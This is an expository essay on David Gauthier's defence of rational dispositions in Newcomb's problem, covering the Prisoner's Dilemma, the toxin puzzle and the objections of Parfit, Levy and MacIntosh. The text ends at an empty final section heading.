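# David Gauthier's "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" and the rationality of dispositions

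## The problem: choosing when someone has predicted your choice

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1932–2023) published "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor (Reflections on Rationality)" in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* (vol. 89, 1988–89, pp. 179–194). In it, he considers how a rational agent should choose when someone who can foresee the choice has already acted on that prediction. His answer relies on dispositions, which are settled ways of deciding that an agent carries from one situation to the next. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, cites the paper as an explicit defence of the view that an agent can choose rationally by acting from a disposition, for instance one that rational principles recommend.

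The 1988–89 paper is part of a longer project. In his best-known book, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that people who accept certain moral limits on the pursuit of their own advantage do better by their own standards. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, reworked the theory and listed the Newcomb paper among the earlier writings that his argument builds on "and sometimes departs significantly from". Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, reads both papers as revisions of the 1986 position that leave its basis unchanged. Even so, a reader cannot assume that a claim from the book or the 1994 article also belongs to the Newcomb paper.

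Gauthier's target is a standard picture of rational choice. In this picture, an agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that reflects how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a one-in-four chance of $100 and a three-in-four chance of nothing has an expected value of $25, and if dollars are a reasonable measure of utility, the agent should pay up to $25 for it. A straightforward maximizer, in Gauthier's terms, always picks the act with the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. She need not be selfish. Gauthier remarks in 1994 that her aim could equally be for the world to go well from her perspective. But there is more than one way to calculate expected utility, and Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the methods give different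 answers.

### Two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine having enormous confidence in a being's power to predict choices. The being has often predicted the reader's choices, never wrongly as far as the reader knows, and has often correctly predicted other people's choices in the situation described below.

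You face two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one. You may take only the closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. A being has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. You know all of this, but you don't know which prediction it made.

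| | It foresaw one-boxing | It foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes needs no probabilities. The million is already either in the closed box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in both columns. It therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world, and it seems plain that one should never choose a dominated act.

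The decision theorist James Joyce retold the story in a way that makes the argument for taking the extra thousand dollars hard to resist. Greene (2018) quotes his version in *Success-First Decision Theories*. A rich psychologist who knows you well stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He says that last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. The payoffs are the same as with the boxes, but most of the mystery is gone, and it is hard to see how refusing the bill could change a balance that was settled on Friday.

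One-boxers start from the predictor's record instead. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Then the two acts have these expected values:

- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000, which comes to (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

With a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The predictor does not have to be nearly so good. One-boxing comes out ahead as soon as *p* passes 0.5005, so a forecaster barely better than a coin would do. (The figure depends on the payoffs; shrink the million and the forecaster has to improve.)

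Nozick found that almost everyone thinks the right choice is obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing.

One-boxers and two-boxers can both present their reasoning as maximizing expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. One-boxers evaluate each choice using the probability that the million is in the box given that choice, so their two calculations use different probabilities. Two-boxers think this confuses a sign with a cause. Since your act cannot change what is in the box, they use your present probability that the million is there, *q*, in both calculations. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

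The two main schools of decision theory disagree about this choice. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. It favours two-boxing because neither act affects the prediction. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It favours one-boxing because learning that you had taken only the closed box would be excellent news about its contents. The dominance argument does not settle the disagreement. As Greene points out, both sides allow dominance reasoning only when the states of the world are independent of the acts. Causal theorists mean causally independent, and the contents of the box meet that condition. Evidential theorists mean that the act is no evidence about the state, and in this case it is very strong evidence. David Lewis, a two-boxer, wrote in *Why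 Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think that, whether or not the million already awaits them, they "have no choice between taking it and leaving it".

The evidential theory supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but a medical case makes trouble for it. In Andy Egan's version, which Greene discusses, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because a single underlying condition tends to cause both. Not smoking would be good news about her health but would not improve it, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. Some evidential theorists reply that Susan can already notice how much she wants to smoke, so she would learn nothing more from the act itself. Whether this reply works in general is disputed. Greene concludes from the two cases that a good theory should recommend one-boxing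 and also let Susan smoke. Such a theory needs a reason for one-boxing other than the evidential one.

### From the prisoners to the predictor

Gauthier came to the predictor from the theory of cooperation, where the central puzzle is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers them the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences, which they would much prefer to early parole. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

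Theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". The dilemma matters to moral philosophers because, as MacIntosh puts Gauthier's thought, moral rules have the same structure: each of us does better if everyone complies than if everyone deviates, but any one of us does better by deviating, whatever the others do. Two straightforward maximizers who reason causally will therefore both defect.

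In 1979 Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He described the Prisoner's Dilemma as "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner", a description that Woodward (2006) disputes in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Lewis's point is easier to see with money in place of prison terms. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with $1,000 to take or leave. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000.

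| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You leave the $1,000 | You: $1,000,000. Other: $1,000,000 | You: $0. Other: $1,001,000 |
| You take the $1,000 | You: $1,001,000. Other: $0 | You: $1,000. Other: $1,000 |

This is a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because taking the $1,000 is better for you in each column, but both players do worse if both take it than if both leave it. Your own payoffs match the Newcomb table cell for cell, with leaving the $1,000 corresponding to one-boxing and the other player's leaving it corresponding to a full box. The same is true of the other player's payoffs, which is why Lewis counted two Newcomb problems.

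The other player's similarity to you can take the place of the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with the extreme case, in which the other player is an exact replica of you and is bound to do whatever you do. This rules out the two outcomes in which you act differently, so you seem to be choosing between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each. A looser resemblance also works. Let *r* be the probability that the other player does the same as you, whichever you do. The expected value of leaving the $1,000 is *r* × $1,000,000, and the expected value of taking it is (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. These are the one-boxer's calculations with *r* in place of *p*. No one has to predict anything, because two similar minds are working on the same question and your conclusion is therefore good evidence of the other player's. The two-boxer can still argue that you cannot affect what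 happens in the other room, so you may as well take the $1,000.

Lewis took the link between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem to show that causal and evidential reasoning conflict in quite ordinary situations, without a superhuman predictor. How closely the two players must resemble each other for this to happen depends on the stakes. With a million against a thousand, almost any resemblance is enough. Suppose instead that the utilities are 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If *r* is the probability that the other player chooses as you do, cooperating has an expected utility of 2*r* and defecting 3 − 2*r*, so evidential reasoning favours cooperation only when *r* exceeds 0.75. Few people have grounds for that much confidence about a stranger. Experimenters have found that real twins cooperate more often than strangers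 do, though nothing suggests that the twins use this argument.

Some philosophers deny that the two puzzles are the same. Howard Sobel granted that many dilemmas fit both descriptions but doubted that all of them do. This seems right, since a partner whose mind is no guide to your own is not a predictor. José Luis Bermúdez made a deeper objection. A player is drawn to one-boxing only if she is confident that the other will match her. But then she no longer takes the unequal outcomes seriously, and without them she faces no temptation and so no dilemma. This objection is strong when the players are exact replicas but much weaker when they are merely alike. At *r* = 0.6, the million-dollar version already favours leaving the $1,000, and the player still expects a mismatch four times in ten.

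In Gauthier's own theory, the players are linked more by insight into each other than by resemblance. As MacIntosh describes them, Gauthier's agents form their characters, examine each other's, and then act. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate in return, so her position is much like that of the predictor, with her partner as the person in front of the boxes. Gauthier gives an example in 1994, adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight, and both would gain by harvesting together. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he cares nothing for his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing, so he won't do it if he is a straightforward maximizer. The neighbour can work this out, so he doesn't help, and each man harvests his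 crops alone.

Evidential decision theory does not solve the farmer's problem. If the neighbour had helped, the farmer would have known it by the time his own turn came, so keeping his side of the bargain would have given him no further evidence about it. Gauthier thinks the fault is more basic. He finds it "surprising and troubling" that someone could repeatedly act successfully on her reasons and, for that very reason, expect to achieve her own aim less well than she might have done.

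Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement about how to design an experiment. One design varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the prediction. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. The other design varies the agent's whole way of deciding and lets the predictor respond to it. One-boxers then tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Both results are correct, and both are about causes and effects. Gauthier asks whether we should judge an agent's rationality act by act or by the way of deciding that produces the acts.

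## Choosing a way to decide: the case for a one-boxing disposition

The farmer bound for Florida loses his neighbour's help because of a decision he has not yet made. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) quotes the end of Hume's original story, where both men lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Gauthier thinks a rational farmer could avoid this. Returning the help would take some work, but the farmer would still be better off than if he had harvested alone.

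To get his neighbour's help, the farmer has to give an assurance that he will return it. The assurance has to be sincere, because Gauthier supposes that the farmer lies badly and that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. But the farmer can't sincerely promise to do something that he expects to have good reason not to do, and a straightforward maximizer who knows he is one expects to have good reason not to return the help. People do sometimes give a sincere assurance and later break it, but Gauthier points out that they cannot choose both at once, since giving the assurance sincerely involves intending to keep it. Of the courses of action that the farmer can choose as a whole, the best is to give the assurance and then honour it.

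Gauthier rejects the possible reply that the farmer has done as well as a rational person in his position could. On this view, people who care about their neighbours, value keeping their word, or lie well would have got the help, and the farmer unsurprisingly does worse because he is not like them. Gauthier thinks this treats rationality as if it were a physical limitation. A bad back would restrict what the farmer can do, but his rationality only affects how he chooses among the things he can do, and he is able to spend a day in his neighbour's field. If he reasons in a way that predictably leaves him worse off than he might have been, Gauthier thinks he has got his reasons wrong.

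Gauthier had made a similar argument about dispositions eight years before the 1994 paper, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). There he responds to the Foole, a character in Hobbes who grants that it is rational to make agreements but asks why it should be rational to keep them. Gauthier answers by comparing ways of deciding. On his test, which Greene quotes, a disposition is rational if and only if an agent who holds it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. He called this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". The detailed argument comes from the book, and both MacIntosh and Greene cite the Newcomb paper alongside it for the same general view.

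### When constraint pays

Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates only under certain conditions, which Mintoff (1993) sets out in full in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* and then simplifies for the two-person case. A constrained maximizer is willing to join a cooperative scheme if it would leave her no worse off than if everyone went their own way, and if it would give her roughly what a fair bargain would. She does her part only when she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, given how likely she thinks the others are to do theirs. She defects, like anyone else, when she meets people who won't cooperate.

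A constrained maximizer compares the expected utility of cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated. Suppose being exploited has a utility of 0, mutual defection 1/3, mutual cooperation 2/3 and exploiting someone else 1, and she thinks her partner is 80% likely to cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected utility of about 0.53 and defecting about 0.87, so a straightforward maximizer would defect. The constrained maximizer cooperates because 0.53 is more than the 1/3 she would get if nobody cooperated.

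A constrained maximizer would lose out if others could not tell what kind of agent she was. Gauthier starts with the opposite extreme, in which everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximizers then cooperate and get 2/3 each. In every other pairing, both players defect and get 1/3. A straightforward maximizer never gets the top score of 1, because nobody will cooperate with him. If half the population are constrained maximizers, a constrained maximizer can expect 1/2 from a random encounter and a straightforward maximizer 1/3. The constrained maximizer does better as long as she has any chance of meeting another.

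Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier also considers agents who are "translucent", whose dispositions others can detect better than chance but not with certainty. Write *u′* for the utility of mutual defection and *u″* for that of mutual cooperation, and keep 0 and 1 for being exploited and exploiting. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect.
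- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one takes him for a cooperator, so that he exploits her.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population.

Both kinds of agent can count on *u′* as a baseline. A constrained maximizer gains *u″* − *u′* whenever she cooperates with another of her kind and loses *u′* whenever someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u′* whenever he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore:

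- constrained maximizer: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- straightforward maximizer: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The first is larger than the second exactly when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second depends on the ratio of the loss from being exploited to the gain from cooperating, and it grows as straightforward maximizers become more common. With *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p*/*q* must exceed 3. If *q* is 0.2, the two dispositions do equally well at *p* = 0.6, and at *p* = 0.8 the constrained maximizer expects 0.43 and the straightforward maximizer 0.40.

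The required ratio depends heavily on the proportion *r*. A ratio a little above 2 is enough when nine people in ten are constrained maximizers, but it has to exceed 11 when only one in ten is. Constraint is therefore much easier to maintain where it is common than to start where it is rare, and Gauthier's argument gives a lone cooperator among defectors no reason to keep her disposition.

The model leaves out the possibility that a constrained maximizer cooperates with another who has misread her and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) improves the argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation. As a rough illustration, suppose each player independently reads the other correctly with the same probability, and a constrained maximizer cooperates whenever she thinks she has met another. With the utilities above and a population split evenly between constrained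 and straightforward maximizers, the constrained ones do better if people read each other correctly more than 75% of the time. That is a demanding standard for strangers, though perhaps not for neighbours who have farmed side by side for years.

Another gap in Gauthier's argument is that he compares only two dispositions, although his own test requires the rational one to do at least as well as *any* alternative. Mintoff notes this but does not think that filling the gap would vindicate straightforward maximization, since he expects some other disposition to do best even if more were compared.

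It is also unclear how two constrained maximizers would start cooperating. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other, but that doesn't settle what either will do, because each may be waiting for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, who looks for some other feature that cooperators could recognize in each other, such as readiness to return cooperation when moving second. This fits the farmers well, because the farmer moves second and knows whether the neighbour has helped. The neighbour only has to work out whether the farmer is the sort of man who would help in return.

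The more serious objection is that Gauthier's agent treats everyone else's disposition as fixed when she compares dispositions, with *r* of them constrained and the rest not. Yet Gauthier insists that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should treat each other's choices as responses to their own expectations, not as fixed features of the environment. He says that the choice among dispositions is only a "heuristic device" and that what matters is which disposition serves its holder best. Mintoff doubts that this helps, because the comparison still holds everyone else fixed. Franssen similarly thinks the argument arguably covers only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not a society of people who are all choosing rationally.

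This is a real difficulty for a theory of morality, which is supposed to give everyone at once a reason to cooperate. It matters much less in Newcomb's problem, where a single actor faces a predictor whose policy for filling the closed box is stipulated, not chosen in response to the actor's disposition. Gauthier's method is therefore easier to apply there than in the setting he built it for.

### From the harvest to the boxes

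Greene connects the farmer's case to Newcomb's problem by assigning dollar values. Suppose the farmer's labour next fortnight is worth $1,000 to him and the neighbour's help is worth $1,000,000. If the neighbour is good at predicting what the farmer will do, the farmer is likely to get the million if he would give up the thousand, and unlikely to get it if he would not. These are Newcomb's payoffs. The only difference is that the farmer already knows whether he has been helped when his own turn comes. His case therefore matches the open-box Newcomb problem, in which the agent sees what the closed box holds before choosing.

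Greene also corrects Gauthier's account of what makes an agent vulnerable in such cases. In 1986 Gauthier supposed that each person is "directly aware of the disposition of his fellows". But the neighbour wants to know what the farmer will do, and knowing the farmer's present disposition doesn't help if it may change before the second harvest. Greene concludes that what Gauthier calls transparency should be understood as being reliably predictable, and that insight into someone's character is just one common way of predicting them. A predictable agent can therefore be in Newcomb's problem with a partner who knows only her habits.

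Greene draws a general rule from Gauthier's 1986 book and the Newcomb paper. If following a plan that includes a certain act maximizes expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should do that act when the time comes. Greene admits to taking a few liberties, since Gauthier writes about dispositions in the book rather than plans. The rule also doesn't specify which earlier time counts, and in some cases what the agent should do depends on it.

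In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 90% of the time about agents of either kind, an agent with a one-boxing disposition can expect $900,000 and an agent with a two-boxing disposition $101,000. The two dispositions break even when the predictor's accuracy is 50.05%. Greene adds that this threshold rises if an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. On a logarithmic scale of utility it is roughly two-thirds, still well below the accuracy of a superhuman predictor.

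The evidential one-boxer does the same arithmetic, but Gauthier interprets the figures differently. Suppose the predictor works by studying what kind of person you are. Your disposition then leads the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and later leads you to take one box or two. If you could settle your disposition before the prediction, you would influence what goes into the box. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning without changing her theory. She would want to be a one-boxer before the prediction because that would cause a better outcome, just as she would want to be vaccinated before an epidemic.

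This gives a reason to one-box without giving Susan a reason to stop smoking. Neither her choice nor her way of deciding affects how her underlying condition arises. As Greene argues, agents who differ only in how they decide about smoking will get cancer equally often, and those who refrain will just miss the pleasure. Agents therefore do better if they are disposed to smoke in Susan's case and to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

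How much this matters depends partly on how often people are in Newcomb's position. Closed-box cases may be very rare, but Greene thinks open-box cases are everywhere, because people decide whether to grant tenure, parole or a security clearance by predicting what the candidate will do afterwards. He also gives an example from his own exercise routine. He normally runs four laps of a park, and when he can't face it he makes a deal with himself to run three. He goes out only if he believes he will stop after three. If he foresees that a fourth lap will seem best once he has finished the third, he expects to run his usual four, so he stays at home. The three laps correspond to the million and the extra lap to the thousand, and Greene is both the predictor and the person predicted.

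The problem also arises for people who aren't selfish. Greene imagines a utilitarian who can have $1,000 sent to an effective charity. She knows that the psychologist has already given the charity $1,000,000 if he expected her to decline the offer. If she always does whatever will do the most good at the time of choosing, she will accept, and the charity will probably get only $1,000.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

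One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Two-boxers accept that they leave with less. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped to develop causal decision theory, replied that irrational people will do well if someone who is very good at predicting behaviour pays well for predicted irrationality. Lewis likewise said that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that by the time two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". On this view, one-boxers' wealth is not a sign that they reasoned well.

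Some imaginary cases do fit this description. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay about Gauthier's view, describes an evil demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low threshold. Falling below the threshold would be very much in your interest, but nobody would conclude that being less rational is therefore more rational. If Newcomb's predictor were like the demon, the two-boxer would have a complete answer.

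Greene argues that the predictor differs from the demon because it responds to the choice it foresees, not to how the agent reaches it. He considers a causal decision theorist who would feel terrible guilt if she took the money. Refusing it is then the best act even by her own theory, and the predictor rewards her for a rational refusal. If she is likely to take the money anyway, against her better judgement, her choice would be irrational, and the predictor leaves her with nothing. Greene adds that, for all anyone knows, the predictor may itself believe that refusing is the rational choice.

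Frank Arntzenius and colleagues offered another defence of two-boxing in 2004. They argued that causal decision theorists would do well in such cases if they could bind themselves in advance, so rational people are being penalised for being unable to do so. Greene replies that a causal decision theorist with enough charm could also do well, by talking the predictor into handing over the benefit whatever he had predicted, yet it doesn't follow that people are being penalised for a lack of charm. An agent who can bind herself has an extra option and so faces a different problem. In the original problem, two-boxers miss out on the million because of the choice they are going to make.

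Greene's answer removes an excuse but does not refute two-boxing, as he acknowledges in his 2018 paper. There he reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis more charitably, as claiming only that the predictor rewards one-boxing and that one-boxing happens to be irrational. That position is consistent, but it requires them to give up the idea that rationality helps people to get what they want. They have to say that two agents with the same goals, the same information and equally good luck can face the same predictor, and that the one who reasons correctly should expect to do far worse. Gauthier found that troubling in the farmer's case, and it is no less troubling when a million dollars is at stake.

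Gibbard and Harper used the open-box version to turn the taunt back on evidential decision theorists. An evidential theorist who can see the contents learns nothing new about them from her choice, so she too takes the extra $1,000. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the other box empty. To come out ahead in both versions, an agent has to be disposed to leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

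But the payoff comparison ranks dispositions, not the acts open to one agent after the predictor has made its prediction. If a one-boxer can see that the box is full, her disposition has already won her the million, and now it only stops her from taking another $1,000. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument of *Morals by Agreement* into two steps: it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it. The figures of $900,000 and $101,000 support the first step. A critic can accept those figures and still deny the second step, as Parfit (2001) does in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

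## Acting on the disposition when another act would pay more

Gauthier's theory depends on the second step, from having a rational disposition to acting on it. Most of his critics attack it there.

### From the plan to the act

Gauthier defended the step in 1994 by answering an imaginary objector about the two farmers. The objector first grants that the farmer has some reason to return his neighbour's help, but says that he has a better reason not to. Gauthier answers that this would again rule out a sincere promise. The objector then suggests that the promise outweighs the day's work when the farmer gives it, but no longer does when he has to do the work. But if the farmer can see this change coming, he still can't sincerely promise, and he harvests alone.

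The objector also suggests that the farmer convince himself, mistakenly, that returning the help would be rational. The farmer could then give a sincere assurance and get his crops in. Gauthier says in a footnote that this objector "might be Derek Parfit".

Gauthier thinks the idea is attractive because people assume that actions are like beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a belief can be useful but false. If acts had a similar standard, and succeeded only when they were best for the agent at the time, deliberation would be a fallible way of finding successful acts, and it might sometimes pay to deliberate badly. Gauthier denies that acts have such a standard. He judges an act by the deliberation behind it, and a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes if she uses it. Her life is affected by the acts that her deliberation makes possible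 as well as by the acts it selects. The way of deliberating that gets the farmer his neighbour's help serves him best, so it is rational, and so is the day's work that results from it.

Gauthier accepts that the objector's position is consistent, but argues that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating. He thinks it is a mistake to accept this when another account avoids it. This argument is not a proof, and he doesn't present it as one. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a theory on which rationality is sometimes a handicap doesn't need the other account.

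### A million for an intention

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in 1983 that tests the step directly. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions. Whether you drink makes no difference to the money.

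Kavka concluded that you can't win the money. Levy (2009) sets out Kavka's reasoning in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. By the time you are due to drink, you will already have the money or not. You will have no good reason to drink and a strong reason not to, and you can see this the night before. But you can't intend to do something you believe you will have no good reason to do. So you can't form the intention, even for a million dollars.

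In the toxin puzzle, the scholar rewards an intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards an act that it foresees. If you sincerely intend to drink the toxin and then change your mind at breakfast, you keep the million and stay well. If you change your mind in front of the boxes, a good predictor will have foreseen it. The toxin puzzle is therefore the purer test of Gauthier's step, because you can refuse to drink and still have the money. Your willingness to drink matters only because you can't sincerely form the intention without it.

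Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. To those who think this mad, he replies that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Suppose you could prove your intention to the scholar by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. You would have a wretched night and then a day's illness, but a million dollars would make up for both. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, which gets you the same money without the wretched night.

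Nobody disputes that the million is worth a day's illness, and that is all the couch case shows. A person strapped to a couch has no choice left in the morning, so the case doesn't show that drinking is rational. MacIntosh (2013) makes the general point in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that when someone locks in her future behaviour, only the act of locking it in has to be rational.

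Levy agrees with Gauthier that it is rational to form the intention to drink, and that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither. He also reports Gauthier's view that you can't plan to form the intention and then change your mind, just as the farmer can't plan to make a sincere promise and then break it.

Levy denies that every act in a rational course must itself be rational. Gauthier calls the course rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. By the same standard, drinking the toxin should be compared with not drinking it, and drinking is worse because it makes you ill for a day. Gauthier therefore needs a reason to judge the act by the course it belongs to instead of by its own outcome, and Levy says he never gives one. You would benefit from believing that the act is rational because the course is, but Gauthier himself accepts that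 a useful belief about rationality can be false.

Levy is a little hard on Gauthier here. The account of deliberation in the 1994 article is meant to provide this reason. If you were going to decide at breakfast whether to drink by considering only the outcome of drinking, you couldn't have formed the intention at midnight. But this only shows that judging acts one at a time can leave you worse off, and Levy can accept that. He leaves open the possibility that Kavka is right and no rational person can win the money.

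Gauthier and Kavka both accept that you can't rationally intend an act you believe to be irrational. Gauthier argues that drinking the toxin is rational because intending to drink it is, while Kavka argues that you can't form the intention because drinking is irrational. Their shared premise can't settle which starting point is right.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit thinks it can be rational to give yourself a disposition that it would be irrational to act on. In one of his examples, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. Until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit finds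 it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational, even though taking the drug was.

Gauthier had replied to an earlier version of the case by arguing that the crazy acts benefit the man, because they convince the robber that the man is out of his mind. Parfit therefore changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, and the crazy acts have no good effects. They still come from an advantageous disposition, which on Gauthier's view is enough to make them rational. This is a strong objection to a theory stated in terms of dispositions. A man who burns his papers because he wants to keep them is hardly deliberating rationally, so the objection may be weaker against the 1994 version of the theory, which requires a rational act to come from rational deliberation.

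The case in Parfit's title takes place on a desert island, where two men can read each other's characters. The first has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the second. The second protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This is sensible, but he is unlucky. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second man acts on his disposition and ignores the threat, they will both die.

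In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to refuse the coconut. He later retreated to the view that an agent need not stick to a disposition once she knows that it has failed to make her life go better. Parfit changes the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer has been good for the man on the whole, because he would otherwise have died some time ago. A rescue party has now landed on the beach, and the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's new position still implies that he should refuse and be blown to pieces.

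Gauthier could retreat further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is in your interests to have it. It could then be rational for the man to hand over the coconut. But Parfit points out that this would undermine the defence of promise-keeping. The farmer benefits from being trustworthy while he is making his agreement, but no longer does once his own crops are in and he is packing for Florida.

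Parfit also rejects the idea that a theory of rationality gains support from being good for those who believe it. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. That belief would still be false, even though it would be worth having. Parfit also doesn't think a theory is undermined by the possibility that being rational is a curse. If someone rewarded us for reasoning badly about matters of fact, we wouldn't call that reasoning good.

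Parfit finished the essay in 1994 and says he had not tried to take Gauthier's most recent work into account, so he doesn't discuss Gauthier's claim that acts have no standard comparable to truth. The comparison with reasoning about facts depends on that claim being wrong, because reasoning about facts is bad when it tends to lead away from the truth, whatever the rewards. The burning manuscripts and the coconut don't depend on the comparison, and they are harder cases for Gauthier to answer.

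### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks that the theory fails on its own terms, because of what he calls the reversion problem. On Gauthier's theory, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that is best to have. Before the neighbour helps, the farmer's best disposition is to return help. Once the neighbour has helped, that disposition can only lose him a day's work, so it is no longer the best one to have. By Gauthier's own test the farmer should drop it, and the neighbour can foresee this. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh notes that Mark Vorobej had used an argument of the same form against Gauthier's defence of nuclear retaliation. It might be best to have a disposition that can't be dropped, but MacIntosh argues that the farmer would then return the help because his disposition makes him, not because he has a reason to.

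Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent who would revert in this way doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that any way of deliberating can avoid the problem while the agent's desires stay the same, because she will keep judging her dispositions by those desires as her circumstances change.

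His solution is for her to change her desires. Before giving his assurance, the farmer should come to care more about keeping this sort of commitment than about having the day free. When the time comes, he will most want to help the neighbour, and he can do so as a straightforward maximizer. He has no reason to change back, because by his new desires that would be a loss. The toxin case could be handled in the same way if you came to want to carry out your intention more than you want to avoid a day's illness.

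MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person could act on the disposition even when another act would benefit her more. Her desires would change by themselves when a change would serve them, much as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. The parallel is doubtful, because evidence for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, while the advantage of having a desire may have nothing to do with the thing desired. Believing that a new desire would be useful seems more like believing that a new belief would be useful, and we don't come to believe something just because the belief would be useful.

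MacIntosh's solution also gives up part of what Gauthier wanted to show. Gauthier stipulated that the farmer cares nothing for his neighbour and places no great value on keeping his word. MacIntosh's farmer keeps his promise because these attitudes have changed. This is a believable account of how people become trustworthy, but it implies that a farmer who kept his original desires would have no reason to return the help.

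### When a threat fails

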